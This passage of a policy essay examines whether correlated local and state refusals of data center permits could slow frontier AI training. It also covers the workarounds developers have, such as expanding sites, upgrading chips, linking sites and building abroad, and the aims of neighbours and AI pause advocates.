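But refusals are not independent. In a simple model, a national event blocks every site at once with probability *c*. Otherwise, localities decide separately, at a refusal rate that keeps each site's overall chance of refusal at 0.9. If *c* is 0.5, that rate is 0.8, and the chance of losing all 10 sites is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or 55 percent.

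| Candidate sites | No common cause | *c* = 0.2 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 41% | 55% |
| 20 | 12% | 26% | 51% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 20% | 50% |

A developer can overcome almost any refusal rate by trying more places, unless a common cause could block every site at once. In that case, the risk of being refused everywhere is at least *c*, the probability of that common cause, however many parcels the company holds.

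Differences between localities help developers. If nine in ten localities always refuse and one in ten always agrees, the average refusal rate is still 0.9, but a developer that can tell which ones will agree needs to apply to only one. Experienced companies are good at predicting this because they employ local land-use lawyers and know the utilities' staff.

### What could make many places refuse at once

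Public opposition to data centers already extends across localities. In a Heatmap poll, more than 7 in 10 Americans opposed new data centers near where they live, up from just over 4 in 10 the previous fall. Communities also learn from one another. Data Center Watch found active opposition groups in 49 states in early 2026. Its *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that by September, some governments were adopting restrictions before any developer had proposed a project.

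A grid shortage affects a whole region. AEP Ohio's wait for transmission applied to every new data center request, so a company with 10 sites around Columbus would have faced the same wait at all of them. It could have looked in another region or generated its own power, but a national shortage of turbines would make generating power harder everywhere.

A state pause replaces many local decisions with one. Suppose a developer has 20 sites, each in a different locality, spread over four states. If each locality independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 sites are refused is 12 percent. If each state instead makes a single decision for all its sites, with the same chance of refusing, that figure rises to 66 percent.

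By August 2026, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, according to McGuireWoods. Pennsylvania had made local consent a condition of state permits, and Texas had halted new grid connections for data centers pending an ERCOT audit. The Texas halt probably matters more than New York's pause because developers plan so many large sites in Texas. Heatmap still described the Texas halt as a state-level moratorium in October. But an audit can end in a few months, and a halt on grid connections does not by itself stop a site with its own power plant.

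### Larger sites and newer chips

Enlarging an existing site is often the quickest way around a refusal, because the company already has land, zoning and some power there. Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts on November 6, 2026, and at 1,246 megawatts later that month, though part of the increase may reflect better information. Epoch AI also reports that several of the largest sites have much more capacity planned than operating.

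Expanding an existing site may not require rezoning, though it can still require an air permit, more electricity or a local vote. Refusals elsewhere make existing sites more valuable, which tends to help companies that built early and hurt newcomers.

A company can also replace its chips. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the record for power has doubled about every ten. Those rates give a rough estimate of how much growth would remain if nobody could add power:

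- Computing capacity grew by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 a year.
- Power grew by a factor of 2^(12/10), or about 2.3 a year.
- Computing per megawatt therefore grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which doubles it in roughly two years.

A complete freeze on new power would greatly slow the growth of the largest clusters but not stop it. Better training methods would let each cluster do more.

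Replacing chips rarely requires a zoning vote, but at this scale it takes time and costs billions of dollars. New chips can need different cooling and electrical equipment. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, changes to accommodate Nvidia's GB200 chips were one of several reasons a campus in Denton, Texas, was delayed from mid-2025 to the end of that year.

### Training across linked sites

A developer that cannot get one huge site can connect several smaller ones. Google said in its 2023 Gemini technical report that it had trained its largest model across multiple data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network to let its Atlanta and Wisconsin campuses work on the same training job.

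Sites training one model together must regularly exchange updates. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, one full update is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A 10-terabit-per-second connection carries that in 1.6 seconds. If each training step takes 20 seconds, the exchange adds 8 percent to the training time, or less if the chips keep computing during it. Google DeepMind researchers have developed DiLoCo, a method in which groups of machines exchange updates hundreds of times less often, but they tested it on models far smaller than today's largest.

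Linking sites can add only modest computing time if the sites and the fiber already exist, but a developer that has to build them needs many more permissions. A gigawatt would take 21 sites of 49 megawatts, just under New York's threshold, or 42 sites of 24 megawatts, just under the limit that four Ohio towns adopted. Each site would need its own land, power connection and cooling. Linking is therefore much more useful to a company that already owns several large campuses than to one trying to stay below every local threshold.

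### Building abroad

Few countries have enough electricity for several gigawatt-scale sites. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that 30 gigawatts equals about 5 percent of average demand in the United States, 2.5 percent in China and 90 percent in the United Kingdom. On those figures, a single gigawatt would be about 3 percent of British demand. A country could host one or two frontier clusters much more easily than it could replace the American building program.

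Companies have begun to build abroad for reasons other than local refusals. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a 1-gigawatt Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. A developer starting from scratch abroad would face construction times like those in the United States, and would also have to negotiate with a foreign government and obtain any American export license the chips require. The federal government has more control over moves abroad than over moves between states.

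### Who wants to use permits to slow AI

Most opponents of data centers are not trying to stop AI training. Koyama and colleagues used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centers, then sorted the opponents' arguments by topic. Resource use made up 42.8 percent of the arguments and secretive or disputed siting 34.2 percent. The remaining topics were political opposition and corporate accountability. Reddit users are not typical of the people who attend county hearings, but their complaints are much the same as those in Hill County and Tucson.

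The best-known national proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, has broader aims. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Progressive Secretary's appeal *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”* lists the bill as S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 and names Demand Progress among the groups campaigning for it. In December 2025 Sanders called for a pause, arguing that democracy needed time to catch up with AI. In May 2026 S&P Global described a federal bill, apparently this one, that would also bar exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections.

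Support for a national data center moratorium grew after the midterm elections. Leading and incoming House Democrats called for one that month, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged his party to act before it lost its Senate majority. But President Trump would probably veto a moratorium, since he had told local officials that summer that they should want data centers.

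AI pause advocates have a different concern. PauseAI, an activist group founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems because it fears that humans could lose control of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with similar fears, has drafted a treaty that would require monitoring of large clusters of AI chips.

For people who fear advanced AI, permits are a practical way to restrain it. A gigawatt site is visible from space and takes more than a year to build, and officials can refuse it under existing laws. Local opponents will also attend a hearing about noise, whereas few people would attend one about the dangers of advanced AI. If refusals slowed the growth of computing, researchers and legislators might have more time to address those dangers.

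The alliance between neighbors and pause advocates is fragile. If a developer pays for its own power plant, cools its chips without evaporating water and builds half a mile from the nearest house, many neighbors may drop their objections, but the danger that worries pause advocates would be unchanged.

### Harmless computing, weaker oversight and expiry dates

A moratorium broad enough to stop a training cluster usually stops hospitals' and banks' data centers as well. Marshall County, Indiana, also included solar farms, batteries and carbon capture in its two-year pause on data centers, and Heatmap's *Why Data Centers Are Turning People Against Renewables* describes similar restrictions on renewable energy elsewhere. A threshold of 25 or 50 megawatts exempts most hospitals' and banks' data centers, but not large inference sites. Pause advocates may accept these side effects, but a legislator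 who wants only to prevent dangerous training would do better with a law about training.

Critics also warn that refusals push training toward places with weaker oversight. Robert Montejo, a lawyer for data center developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoria can shift projects to competing jurisdictions. Some supporters of restrictions agree. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project's move across the state line from Memphis. The institute proposes a temporary national moratorium, which would remove the incentive to move within the country. The chip export ban in the federal bill is meant to remove the incentive to move abroad, although it could not stop training in a country with its own chips.

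A company that moves a training cluster to another state escapes some kinds of oversight but not others. Air and water rules change at a state line, but California's SB 53 regulates the developer of a frontier model, so moving a cluster from Virginia to West Virginia would not by itself free the company from it. A move abroad could weaken both kinds of oversight and would make the site harder for American officials to inspect. The objection that relocation weakens oversight is therefore much stronger against a national pause without export controls than against a county's refusal.

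Moratoria also expire, half of them within about a year. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day pause in less than five weeks, after adopting a new zoning district. If developers spend a pause buying land and ordering equipment, construction may catch up quickly once the pause ends. Supporters can reply that officials often extend a pause, as DeKalb County, Georgia, has done several times, or make the ban permanent. In Monterey Park, 88 percent of voters approved a permanent ban.

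A one-year delay can also matter, since the largest cluster's computing capacity more than triples in that time. But a local pause delays only one site, and companies can still build a larger cluster elsewhere. Even a national delay would make AI safer only if someone used the time to improve safety research or pass AI laws. The studies counties commission during their pauses are about wells, noise and electricity rates rather than AI safety.
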